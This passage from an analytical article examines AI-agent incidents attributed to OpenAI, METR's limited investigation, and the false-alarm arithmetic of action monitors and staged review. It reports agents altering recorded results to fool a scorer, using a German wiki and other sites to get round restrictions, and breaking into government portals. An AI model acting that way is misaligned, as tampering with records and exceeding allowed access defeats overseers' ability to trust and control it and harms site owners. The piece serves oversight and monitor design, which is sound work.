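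The records were not entirely reliable either, because agents had altered the recorded results of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different logs or different attempts. An action monitor can't be trusted if its record of the actions is unreliable, so developers need to keep that record where agents can't change it.

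### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI set a narrow scope for METR's investigation. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, after staff had dealt with the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack, so it did not check the company's account of how staff handled those alerts or its claim that the new monitor would have caught the attack.

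OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR admits that some of its decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It stands by its findings, but that influence shows why an investigator shouldn't have to depend on the goodwill of the company it is investigating.

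According to The Decoder, METR would like to see fuller investigations that establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Six days was enough to describe what the agents did, but not to answer those questions.

Outsiders have also found incidents that OpenAI had not made public. The takeover of the German wiki became public because researchers investigated it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, and that the agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator had started deleting their pages. The administrator noticed the problem without an AI monitor.

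A few days later, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. The report drew on six independent investigations and noted that the behaviour did not amount to hacking. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the agents' activity was more extensive than the company had disclosed, and that he was concerned about reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

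If OpenAI already knew about the activity in these cases, its monitoring worked and the failure was in disclosure; otherwise, its monitoring missed thousands of edits to a public website. Reuters reported that officials knew about the wiki, but that doesn't establish whether they knew about the other sites.

Comparing two independent searches could give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's review finds 40 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and 10 are on both lists. OpenAI has found half of the outside researchers' incidents. If it has also found half of all incidents, there are about 80 in total, and both searches have missed about 30. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches are more likely to find conspicuous incidents. A real estimate would require OpenAI to share its full list with someone who could compare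 the two.

The number of known incidents is also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches more thoroughly will usually find more and can therefore look more dangerous. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. Its models may have behaved better than other companies' models, they may have had fewer opportunities, or its search may have been less sensitive.

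It is equally hard to tell how much good the monitors did. Nobody has compared the number of incidents in similar groups of agents with and without a monitor. OpenAI found out about the New South Wales breach much faster than the Medicare breach, but by then it had changed its training environments, its rules and how alert its staff were, as well as its monitoring.

### Why most alerts are false

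Companies should monitor more than they did, since so much went unnoticed. But if they monitor every run and flag anything suspicious, people will have to read false alarms, and the rarer violations are, the more false alarms there will be for each real one.

Suppose a company has one million agent runs a day and one run in 100,000 contains a violation. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both better than auto mode's launch figures. There are 10 violations a day, of which the monitor catches 9.5 on average. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 runs, or about 1,000. The share of alerts that are real is:

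9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

A person who read each of these alerts would typically see about a hundred false ones for every real one. If they did this all day, they would probably start dismissing alerts after a glance, as users of coding agents do with permission requests.

Raising recall barely helps. A monitor that caught every violation but had the same false-positive rate would catch 10 violations instead of 9.5, and 99% of its alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one acceptable run in 105,000. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the company would need to test the monitor on about 315,000 runs it knew to be acceptable and get no false alarms.

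Staged review is a more practical solution. A second monitor rechecks the first one's alerts, as in auto mode, and people see only the alerts it keeps. The second monitor might keep 90% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms, which is close to what Anthropic's published figures imply for auto mode.

| Stage | Violations remaining | Acceptable runs remaining | Share that are violations |
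|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first monitor | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second monitor | about 8.6 | about 50 | 15% |

If each alert took a person 30 minutes, the first monitor alone would keep about 21 people busy around the clock, while one or two people could handle the second. They would also find a real violation in about one alert in seven, which is often enough to keep them paying attention.

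The drawback of the second monitor is that it dismisses about one more real violation a day. The calculation also assumes that the second monitor will remove most of the first one's false alarms. If both monitors flag the same harmless behaviour, the second might remove only half of them, and the company would still need about 11 people on duty. Giving the second monitor information that the first didn't have would make such shared mistakes less likely.

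Reviewing alerts in stages also takes time, which matters when an agent can do serious damage within minutes. A company can avoid this problem by pausing a run as soon as the first monitor flags it and reviewing it afterwards. In this example, it would pause only about one run in 1,000. Most work can tolerate that if stopping halfway is safe. Searching old records is less urgent but involves more runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one pass through a billion runs would produce a million false alarms.

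Large incidents are easier to detect than these figures suggest, because many agents misbehave at once. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and these chances were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. A monitor with 95% recall would flag about 665. Grouping those alerts by source would show hundreds from the same test, which would be very hard to mistake for ordinary false alarms.

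Grouping alerts wouldn't have helped much with the Medicare breach. A single agent broke into the portal while doing routine research, so the monitor would have had to recognise the violation from that one run.
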